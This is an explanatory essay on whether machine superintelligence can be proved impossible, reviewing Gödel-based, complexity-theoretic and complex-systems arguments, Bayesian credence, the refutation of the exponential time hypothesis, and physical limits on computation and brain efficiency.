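# Can machine superintelligence be ruled out, and how should an uncertain risk of catastrophe be weighed?

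## What does it mean to call superintelligence possible or impossible?

Superintelligence usually means a machine, or a system of machines, that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. Some researchers expect one within a few years and fear that it could cause human extinction. Others think that the idea is confused, or that something in mathematics or physics will keep machines near the human level. The dispute is partly about computers, but much of it is about what evidence could show that such a machine cannot exist, what to believe without that evidence, and how much a catastrophe that may never happen should count in decisions made now.

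### The two definitions

The definition of superintelligence that Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It concerns only a machine's performance, whatever goes on inside. The philosopher Vincent Müller takes the same approach to AI in general. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) counts any computational system as AI if it shows complex behaviour that helps it reach goals, and leaves open whether such systems "truly" have intelligence. Many familiar objections hold that machines cannot understand, or cannot be conscious. Even if such an objection is correct, it does not rule out superintelligence unless it also identifies a task at which the machine would fail.

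Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. People disagree about which person and which tasks to use for the comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10%. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The business professor Ethan Mollick prefers a comparison with most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. By that test, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Claude Fable 5.2, the top public model of the AI company Anthropic, "almost" AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that the AI systems of the day were already AGI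 against five families of definition. The claim held under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. It was undecided under the economic family because there was too little evidence about replaced labour.

The words "greatly" and "virtually all" make the definition of superintelligence somewhat vague too, but this is less of a problem because the margin is so wide. People can argue for years about whether a machine equals an educated adult, but they would have much less to argue about if it beat the best physicists, negotiators and engineers at their own work.

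The word "virtually" also matters, because it means the machine need not excel at everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no system with finite resources could meet one well-known definition of AGI, which asks for high performance across a wide range of tasks, and that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way either. Both points are strong objections to the possibility of a machine that excels at literally everything, but weak ones to a machine that outperforms people in the domains people care about, since people manage those domains with finite resources.

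### Four claims that share one word

"Superintelligence is possible" can mean at least four things, and arguments on both sides tend to slide between them.

The weakest claim is that superintelligence is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A round square is not possible even in this sense, but a perpetual-motion machine is, because one can describe, without contradiction, a wheel that turns forever with no friction or fuel.

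The perpetual-motion machine fails the next test, physical possibility. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, even if no one knows how to build it. A city on the floor of the Atlantic is physically possible.

Whether people can build something by a given date, such as a city on the floor of the Atlantic by next summer, depends on money, engineering, politics and luck as well as physics. The claim that they can is the most demanding of the four and the one forecasters usually argue about. If it is true, the thing is physically possible, and therefore logically possible too. But missing a deadline, even ten times, doesn't show that the thing is physically impossible.

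Calling superintelligence epistemically possible means something different, that nothing people know rules it out. This is a claim about human knowledge and doesn't directly tell us anything about machines. Something can be epistemically possible even though it is logically impossible. Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was false. A proof found with AI then showed that its falsehood had always been logically impossible. So a person who says "for all anyone knows, superintelligence is possible" is reporting ignorance and has not yet offered evidence that superintelligence can exist.

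Survey answers of "never" can obscure these distinctions. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents, most of them AI researchers or philosophers of AI, by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. Twenty-eight of them, about one in six, did so for the 90% mark, but only two did for the 10% mark. Most of those who ticked "never" were therefore saying that they would never be 90% confident such a machine existed, not that nobody could build one.

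### Why the two verdicts need different evidence

Building one superintelligence would show that superintelligence is physically possible, even if nobody could explain why it worked. Showing that it is impossible is much harder, because the claim covers every possible design, on any hardware and with any training method, including methods nobody has thought of. Failed attempts cannot establish such a claim, however many there are; it requires a proof or a law of nature. People failed for some two thousand years to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, but it was Pierre Wantzel's proof in 1837 that showed it was impossible. Perpetual motion is ruled out by the laws of thermodynamics.

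This asymmetry concerns what would settle the question for good, not how likely each answer is beforehand. The lack of a disproof is a poor reason to believe a claim. Nobody has proved telepathy impossible, for example, and few people worry about it. A sceptic may likewise reasonably think superintelligence very unlikely without having proof that it is impossible.

Superintelligence differs from telepathy in having separate evidence for its possibility. Human brains are physical objects, so the laws of nature evidently allow matter to reach the human level of ability. Going well beyond that level takes a further argument, and here careful sceptics and believers are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls responsible AI scepticism, a position he leans towards. Such sceptics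 think that progress may be slower, and the resulting systems more uneven and less powerful, than enthusiasts expect, but they do not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate. Williams concedes that he knows of no knockdown argument on the sceptical side.

Suppose, then, that a discovery does go against superintelligence. It could do three quite different things.

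A discovery could prove that superintelligence is impossible, by showing that its definition is contradictory or that any such machine would break a physical law. It could instead reveal a limit on how well any machine can perform in some domain, perhaps because the domain is too unpredictable or because the necessary experiments take years however clever the experimenter is. Such limits would rule out superintelligence as defined here only if they were at most slightly above the best human performance in many domains at once. Even then, a system equivalent to a million tireless experts would be formidable. Or the discovery could merely make superintelligence less likely, as a long stall in AI progress would, since progress could resume later. Headlines announcing that AI has reached its limit nearly always rest on this weaker kind of evidence.

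### Credence, Bayes' rule and expected value

Saying how much weaker requires numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 should think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

Bayes' rule tells a person how to change a credence when evidence comes in. Take someone whose prior, meaning the credence they hold before the evidence, is 0.5 that superintelligence will exist by 2100. AI progress then stalls for five years. Suppose that a stall like this would occur in 20% of the futures that do contain superintelligence by 2100, and in 60% of the futures that do not. (These figures are invented for the arithmetic.) Now picture 100 equally likely futures, 50 with superintelligence and 50 without. The stall occurs in 10 of the first 50 and in 30 of the other 50. That makes 40 futures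 with a stall, of which 10 contain superintelligence, so the new credence is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.25$$

The likelihood ratio determines how much evidence should shift the odds of a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, so odds of 1 to 1 become odds of 1 to 3. However dramatic it looks, evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

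Under the same rule, calling superintelligence impossible means giving it a credence of zero. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly zero, meaning evidence that could not have turned up if superintelligence were possible, can lower a positive credence to zero. A sound proof of impossibility would qualify, but anything weaker would leave the credence above zero. A person who starts at zero stays there even after seeing a working superintelligent machine, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. This is a good reason to assign zero only to contradictions.

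Deciding what to do takes more than a credence. The standard method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1% chance of burning down over the next few decades, an expected loss of $3,000. A $500 sprinkler that halves the chance of losing the house saves $1,500 on average, so it is worth buying even though the owner can be 99% sure the house would survive without it. The same calculation leads to much stranger conclusions when the probability is tiny and the loss is the whole human future, and there is serious disagreement about whether to act on them.

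### Where machines stood in December 2026

Thirty years ago, these tools would have had a rather abstract use. By December 2026, AI systems already surpassed people in some fields, and the question was about the step beyond them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among the new model's results two solved problems in black hole physics and a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step, finished in 30 hours. The same model still fails at much ordinary paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to game development, and had human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work in place of the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic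 reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, which casts doubt on the idea that the first score reflected a deep barrier. But the second score does not mean that machines are 41.3% of the way to superintelligence. The index compares the machine with one hired professional per project, so even a perfect score would amount to parity with competent freelancers, and superintelligence requires a wide lead over the best people alive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported on an earlier version of the model, Fable 5, in 2026, found that success did not drop as projects took people longer. Current models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra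 at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

### Possible, soon and dangerous

Whether superintelligence is possible, whether it is coming soon and whether it would be dangerous are separate questions. Superintelligence might be physically possible but centuries away, or it might arrive next year and do mostly good. A system well short of superintelligence could also do great harm if people misused it or if it had the wrong goals.

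Müller and Bostrom found, in an old survey, that two groups gave similar odds of superintelligence but different odds of catastrophe. They asked respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human professions would exist one day, and then to estimate how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of it and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave a median of 60% for superintelligence, and members of the Greek association for AI gave 55%. For existential catastrophe, the conference participants gave an average of 18% and the Greek members 6%.

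## Could a mathematical proof show that superintelligence is impossible?

Computer science has impossibility proofs like Wantzel's. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove similar limits on machine intelligence. Most of them focus on human-level intelligence rather than superintelligence, on the reasonable assumption that a machine unable to equal people could hardly surpass them. But "human level" means something different in nearly every one of these arguments, and the meaning used greatly affects what each argument would prove.

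### Arguments from Gödel and Turing

The oldest argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are lists of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement, G, that is true but has no proof in that system. He made G equivalent to the claim that the system contains no proof of G. A system that proved G would contradict itself, so a consistent system contains no such proof, and G is therefore true.

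In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at length. Intelligence here means the ability to recognise truths of arithmetic. They assume that some formal system F captures everything a human mathematician can establish about arithmetic. F cannot prove its own statement G, but a mathematician who has followed Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, which contradicts the assumption. Since F could be any formal system, they conclude that no machine has the abilities of a human mathematician.

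The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But on Lucas's assumption, F completely describes the mathematician's reasoning, including any mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, give as the core objection that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

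People also have something like Gödel statements of their own. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with roughly this sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree that it is true, but nobody takes that as a sign that he is less intelligent.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to statements constructed so that one particular system cannot prove them, and mathematicians hardly ever need such statements. Gödel's theorem applies to every computer, yet computers have recently solved major open problems in mathematics. Penrose suspected that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but if it does, engineers might one day build a machine that uses them too.

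Max Schlereth's 2025 "infinite choice barrier" also draws on the theory of what programs can decide. Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. The proposed theorem is that, for any algorithm and any margin of error, a sufficiently rich infinite space of problems includes one on which the algorithm misses the best answer by at least that margin. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting property of behaviour. This means that no general method can certify which programs always answer well, but it doesn't show that no program answers well. An algorithm could also miss one problem in an infinite space and still beat every human on the rest, since people miss problems too, as Schlereth grants.

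Schlereth adds that a machine with a fixed set of symbols could never form a really new concept, such as Einstein's relative time. But Einstein published relativity using the existing German alphabet and existing mathematical notation.

### What an accurate and trusted machine cannot do

Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method more carefully and reach a narrower conclusion. They consider a system that can answer a question or abstain. The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if a group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at the human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once.

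The proof uses the task of checking that a program stops on every input. For an AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program S that takes as input a program P and a record of a computation. S checks whether the record is a genuine run of A on P. If it is, and the run ends with the verdict that P stops on every input, S runs P on the same two inputs and then outputs something different from P's output. In all other cases, S stops at once.

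People who trust A can solve a problem that A cannot, which is to prove that S always stops. They can prove it because S only runs programs that have passed A's check, and by assumption A makes no mistakes. A can never confirm that S always stops. If it did, someone could give S the record of that run together with a copy of S itself, and S would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

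The theorem is sound, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning, to finding paths through graphs, and to systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. But it does not rule out superintelligence. Under their definition, a system is disqualified if it misses a single problem, whereas a superintelligent machine may still miss some. The theorem would not apply to a machine that made one mistake in a million answers, because such a machine would not count as accurate.

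The human advantage is also slight. It comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate, and A can itself report that if A is accurate, S always stops. If A were replaced by a flawless and universally trusted logician whose reasoning a computer could simulate, people who trusted the logician would have the same advantage over the logician. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI, and that looser versions of their definitions may well be compatible. Their result matters more for how far people can rely on a powerful machine than for whether they can build one.

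### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their argument on the brain rather than on logic. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the premises of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The human brain is a complex system. Engineering human-level intelligence requires software that emulates the human "neurocognitive system", which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. But nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and so is a machine that exceeds people.

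Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and if averaging over space and time loses information about it. Such systems pose a serious difficulty for machine learning, which works best when new cases resemble old ones. A conversation can develop in a way that no earlier conversation has, and they conclude that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

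Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replies that they have shown at most a practical limit of present mathematics. They repeatedly qualify their claims, saying that no "known" type of model or no "existing" form of mathematics will do. Impossibility would follow only if no other kind of mathematics could ever do the job, and they offer no proof of that. Rapaport also points out that they overlook some existing mathematics. They list three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he adds three more, one of which had featured in AI research at his and Smith's university for some forty years.

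Rapaport also denies that a machine must emulate the brain to reach human-level intelligence. Emulating a process means copying how it works inside, while simulating it, in Rapaport's usage, means only producing the same outputs from the same inputs. A pocket calculator, for example, gets the right product without copying the steps of a schoolchild's long multiplication. Since people differ widely in ability, a human-level machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

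Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, and they argue that complex traffic makes it unattainable. Rapaport answers that self-driving cars should be compared with human drivers, who sometimes crash. People get around in a complex world without predicting it exactly, so intelligence cannot require exact prediction. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), machines manage complexity in a similar way, by producing a probability distribution of likely outcomes that a computer can handle.

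Landgrebe and Smith also hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Current models converse so well that Landgrebe and Smith must argue that fluency falls short of mastery. Their case now supports only the expectation that trained systems will fail in unfamiliar situations. This is relevant to what engineers can build by a given date, but not to whether superintelligence is physically possible.

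### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. But they claim that nobody can produce one by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^3$. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is a million steps, while an exponential such as $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to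 find one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If P does differ from NP, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it, drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Strings of bits encode both, with $n$ bits for a situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, for an algorithm $A$ that meets this condition:

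$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In the formula, $s$ is a random situation from $\mathcal{D}$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in $s$. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The standard is deliberately very low, since $A$ only has to beat guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than one over some polynomial. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of finding such a program is not negligible.

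To show that the task is intractable, they connect it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved to be NP-hard. In that problem one sees samples of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The question is which. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could run it on the samples several times and test the best resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it did not, there is none. The learning method would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly. So if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, no such learning method exists. (Ruling out random choices as well is a slightly stronger assumption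 than P differing from NP, but experts find it about as credible.)

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They also infer that today's systems are "decoys" whose faults careful testing will expose.

The most detailed objection comes from Guerzhoy (2024), who points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ in two ways. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the problem, but for any distribution that a computer can quickly sample when they prove the theorem. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and the scenes people look at have the regularities of natural images. A method might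 learn from data like this and fail on arbitrary data. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every pattern that a fast program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy then applies the proof to a task that machines have already learned, predicting the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Every step works as before when this task replaces human behaviour, so the proof would rule out learning it. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same steps would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

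Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. That restriction is far too loose, because it allows a distribution in which every "behaviour" comes from a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be unpredictable, or is gibberish that no person would say. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that Dr. Ingenia's idealised task must be easier than the real one because the data are perfect and the bar for success is low. But they made it harder by requiring success on every distribution. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the intractability claim in a 2026 article.

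One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, for example, and the outputs of some algorithms are extremely hard to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this approach would help much. People do long calculations on paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include the working. No learner could predict a person's encrypted messages without the secret key, but few people would count that as a failure of intelligence.

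A repaired proof would also have to show that no feasible inductive bias would make human behaviour learnable. Inductive bias is the set of tendencies a learner starts with. The network that mastered ImageNet had a design that suits images, and children, though they learn human behaviour largely from other people, start with brains that evolution has shaped. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

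Van Rooij and colleagues expect impressive performance in simple situations to break down as situations approach real-world complexity. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less successful on freelance projects that took people longer, which fits poorly with that prediction, although length is not quite the same as complexity. Even a flawless version of the theorem would apply only to machines that behave like people, and a machine can outperform people without behaving like them. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years with moves that often look nothing like a human's.

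### What a successful proof would need

A proof that superintelligence is impossible has to give a mathematically precise definition of an ability that a superintelligent machine would need. Some of the definitions above are too demanding because they require solving every solvable problem, which no person does. The others are irrelevant because they require a machine to resemble people, which it does not have to do to outperform them.

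The proof must also allow for human intelligence. If its premises hold for any physical system that processes information, they hold for brains, so a theorem that rules out human-level ability must contain a mistake. In principle, a theorem could permit human-level ability and forbid anything much above it, but it is hard to see why a general fact about computation would set the limit near human ability in one domain after another. Well-designed codes, for example, may be unbreakable for any machine or person, so this limit would not help people keep up with machines.

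Proving that a problem is hard in the worst case is not enough to rule out superintelligence. Computer scientists call a problem hard if some of its instances are hard, and the instances that matter in practice may be easy. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables meets a set of conditions. It is NP-hard, but Guerzhoy notes that it is easy if every condition involves only two variables. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, an online essay, makes a similar point about proteins. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids folds may be intractable, but evolution has kept the chains that fold reliably, and the AI system AlphaFold succeeded in predicting how those fold.

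Finally, the proof has to exclude good approximations. Van Rooij and colleagues rightly try to do this by setting a very low bar, while Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the perfect model. Such theorems exist for particular problems. For example, a city may want to watch every street by placing cameras at as few junctions as possible. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. The unique games conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to approximate certain problems, implies that no fast method can guarantee a clearly better ratio unless P equals NP. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture, as Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More*. But this limit too applies to the worst possible city, and a planner may do much better in a real one.

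### A hardness assumption that failed

Proving that no algorithm can solve a problem quickly is so difficult that computer scientists mostly assume no fast algorithm exists and work out the consequences. Attempted proofs tend to assume some claim about all algorithms without proving it. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, found this fault in a published argument that solving SAT requires something close to trying every possibility.

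One of the most widely used assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each condition. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try. Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but under ETH every algorithm still needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions with more variables and implies ETH.

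OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The ratio of $\log\log n$ to $\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for every positive $c$, the algorithm runs in less than $2^{cn}$ time on large enough inputs. A computer has checked the proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that Anthropic followed with its own paper and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

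The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (conditions), a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store an input that large.

The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so ETH can be false while P differs from NP. The refutation therefore doesn't affect arguments that assume only that P differs from NP. It does disprove the assumption behind results that relied on ETH or SETH, such as lower bounds on the time needed to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another.

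None of the arguments against human-level machines assumed ETH. Those built on Gödel's and Turing's work need no hardness assumption, and Landgrebe and Smith rely on claims about complex systems. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues needs NP-hard problems to be intractable, and that assumption stands. Only their description of the required resources as "astronomical" loses some support, because ETH was the usual reason for expecting the time to solve NP-hard problems to grow so quickly. If P differs from NP, that time grows faster than every polynomial, but it could still grow slowly enough to be manageable for problems of realistic size.

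The episode also bears on how confident anyone should be in the remaining assumptions. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, one had been disproved and the other proved. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes notes, by then about two years old, on why experts believed several hardness claims, among them that P differs from NP. The first reason given for each claim is that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed. For P and NP, the notes add a better reason, though still not a proof: a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which seems too good to be true.

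Even a proof that P differs from NP would do little to keep machines near the human level, because the limit would also apply to human brains, unless they can do something that computers cannot. It might not limit machines much in practice either. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) recall a 2022 article that described AI filling in and checking the details of a research paper's proofs as a distant prospect. Within five years AI was finding the proofs itself, although P versus NP was still unresolved. Fortnow and Gasarch can now think of almost no real-world problem, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P to equal NP.

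## Could physical or practical limits keep machines close to human ability?

Even if no theorem rules out superintelligence, a law of physics or a hard engineering problem might keep machines near the human level. Any such limit must allow what the human brain already does with about 1.4 kilograms of matter and roughly 20 watts.

### What the brain proves

If people's abilities come from the physical workings of their brains, then human-level intelligence is physically possible. Someone who thinks those abilities depend partly on an immaterial soul can reject this argument, but few AI sceptics object on those grounds.

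The proof doesn't show that engineers can find a design that works, or that silicon is a suitable material. It also isn't evidence for or against abilities above those of the best humans. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not that anything could fly faster than sound.

One argument that machines could far exceed human ability is that human brains evolved under limits that don't apply to data centres. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners survive, and those brains had to run on the food available and fit inside skulls narrow enough for birth. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if the best human brain were also about the best that physics allows.

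Another argument is that many copies of an expert-level system could together outperform people, even without a better design. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many researchers one company could replace if its AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than current ones. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day for a person. Dividing these figures gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with the tenfold error either way that Chan and colleagues allow for. A workforce of that size would far outdo any human laboratory at work that can be divided into parts. But Chan and colleagues admit that even a huge number of mediocre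 researchers may be no substitute for one genius, so it might not outdo people at work that depends on a single brilliant idea.

### What a discovery would have to find

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known argument that human-level machines would lead to far more intelligent ones. He argued that people will build a machine of human-level intelligence, though he allowed centuries for this step. In his argument, they or the machine will then improve the method that produced it and make a machine more intelligent than any person. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it will design a more intelligent one, and the process will repeat until some machine is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

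Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He also lists ways in which the steps themselves could fail. Together they amount to a list of what a discovery against superintelligence would have to find:

- The range of possible intelligence ends at the human level or just above it.
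- Higher levels exist, but designers of human intelligence are not clever enough to reach them.
- Each gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in the ability to design the next system, and progress peters out.
- Machines get better at designing machines, but other abilities, such as scientific or political skill, do not improve along with this one.
- People or machines choose not to go on, or someone prevents them.
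- A war, a disaster or a shortage of money or energy interrupts the work.

Only the first item would make superintelligence physically impossible. The second would leave it possible in principle but out of reach. The last two concern what people will do and what will happen to them, and Chalmers thought obstacles of this kind were the most serious.

The third item has attracted the most argument. Chalmers expected gains in intelligence to bring at least proportionate gains in design ability. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the first days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he adds that Turing's achievement is a reason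 to think the difference in design ability was large. Both replies seem right, and settling the matter will take data on how research productivity changes.

### How much room physics leaves

The first item on the list would be easier to believe if the brain were already close to the physical limits of computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. At temperature $T$, with $k$ for Boltzmann's constant, the minimum at body temperature is

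$$E = kT\ln 2 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.69 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. If each passes on about one signal a second, a rough but common estimate, the brain's 20 watts come to $2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per signal, about 70 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A signal may do much more than erase one bit, but even if it did the work of a thousand erasures, the brain would still use about 70,000 times the minimum.

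Current chips are no closer to the limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts to perform about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, or $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. But machines can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre covers about 200 million metres a second. A nerve signal at top speed takes a little over a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light in a fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Nerve cells also rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs through billions of cycles a second.

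Getting closer to these limits may still be very hard. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect one way of making chips to stop improving, but not to expect machines to stop near the brain's level of performance, since the brain runs on 20 watts with components far slower than transistors. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits must eventually end any acceleration in AI, but say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

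### Does more computation mean more intelligence?

This spare room would matter little if extra computation stopped making machines more intelligent. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each task, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew linearly.

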